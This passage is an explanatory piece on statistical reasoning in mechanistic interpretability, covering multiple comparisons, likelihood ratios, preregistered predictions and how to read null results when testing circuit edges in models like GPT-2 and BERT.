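Researchers can also try many analyses of the same edges. Méloux and colleagues varied settings including four gradient methods, two ways of combining prompts and three ways of patching, which make 24 combinations. If each combination had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false result, the chance of at least one false result would be 71 per cent. The real figure would be lower because the analyses share data, but still well above 5 per cent. Readers can't see this higher risk if a paper reports only the combination that worked.

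Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that relying too much on intuition had already led to misleading conclusions, and that researchers should use intuition to develop hypotheses that an experiment could refute. In practice, a researcher could explore freely on one set of prompts, then write down the metric, the direction of the patch, the cut-off, the null comparison and the result they expect before looking at a second set. If there is no obvious reason to prefer one of the 24 combinations, they could instead report them all.

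### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

A result is strong evidence for a mechanism if it would be much less likely without one. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

(probability of the result if the mechanism exists) / (probability of the result if only a confound does).

The odds after seeing the result are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. In the screening example, the odds that an edge is real start at 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. An edge passes with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.01 if it isn't, so the ratio is 80. The new odds are 80 to 199, which is the 29 per cent probability from before. An independent repeat multiplies the odds by another 80, which raises the probability to 97 per cent. If a stable confound would make the edge pass again whether or not it is real, the ratio for the repeat is about 1 and the odds don't change.

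A null comparison estimates the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how often similar results occur without the mechanism. The numerator, how often they occur with it, is harder to estimate, but researchers can test a method on models with known circuits to see how often it detects a real edge. A p-value alone is not a likelihood ratio, so a result that occurs 4 per cent of the time under the null is weak evidence if it would occur only 8 per cent of the time with the mechanism.

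Suppose a researcher thinks that a head acts on one particular later head, and the odds are 1 to 20 before the analysis. The probabilities here are illustrative:

| Evidence so far | If the mechanism exists | If only a confound does | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak score | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 9% |
| A score that survives controls | 0.4 | 0.04 | 10 | 33% |
| The same score and a correct prediction on new prompts | 0.3 | 0.002 | 150 | 88% |

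A weak score is little evidence of a real connection, because a source with large outputs would often produce the same score without one. Controlling for row effects and shared directions makes the score much less likely under a confound. It also makes the score less likely when the connection is real, because the controls remove some real connections.

The last case adds a prediction that the researcher wrote down beforehand. For example, swapping the source's signal should make the target attend to the other name on new prompts, while swapping the signals of other heads of similar size should not. In this example, the prediction comes true 75 per cent of the time if the mechanism is real, and 5 per cent of the time if the score came only from a confound that the controls missed. A successful prediction therefore multiplies the ratio by 15. A vague prediction, such as that patching the source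 will change the output, might come true 90 per cent of the time with the mechanism and 80 per cent without it, so its success would multiply the ratio by only about 1.1.

Researchers shouldn't multiply ratios from tests that share the same errors. Ten analyses of one set of prompts may amount to little more evidence than one.

Some tests can't separate two explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this for the OR example, where either A or B is enough. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly when a researcher sets everything outside them to zero, so the likelihood ratio between any two is 1. Setting A to 1 on an input without the signal rules out {B}, because the full model then outputs 1, as {A, B} predicts, while {B} predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way. In a large model, researchers often don't know which intervention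 would separate the explanations.

### What a null result supports

A low score is strong evidence against an edge only if the method would probably have detected the edge. In the screening example, 20 per cent of real edges and 99 per cent of false ones score below the cut-off, so a low score is about a fifth as likely for a real edge as for a false one. If the researcher initially gave the edge a 50 per cent chance of being real, a low score reduces that to about 17 per cent. If the attention is saturated or a backup takes over, the method might detect only 30 per cent of the real edges affected, and the same low score would reduce the probability only to about 41 per cent.

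A non-significant result also doesn't show that the effect is zero. For a logit difference of 3, an estimate of 0 rules out most effects that matter if its standard error is 0.02, but not if it is 1. Two of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, equivalence and independence, have this problem because a circuit passes when the test finds no clear violation, which is more likely with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues note that they did not study how often these tests miss a real violation.

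A score that is no higher than in a randomised model doesn't support the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is absent either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of probing BERT for parts of speech, where only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on randomised models. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information, but much of it comes directly from the tokens.

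A failed prediction can be stronger evidence. In the example with a score that survived the controls, the predicted intervention would fail 25 per cent of the time if the mechanism exists and 95 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A failure would reduce the probability that the mechanism exists from 33 to about 12 per cent. The researcher might respond that a backup head had hidden the effect, which is possible in GPT-2 small. If so, the effect should appear once the backup head is held at its original output, and the researcher can test this on another set of prompts.
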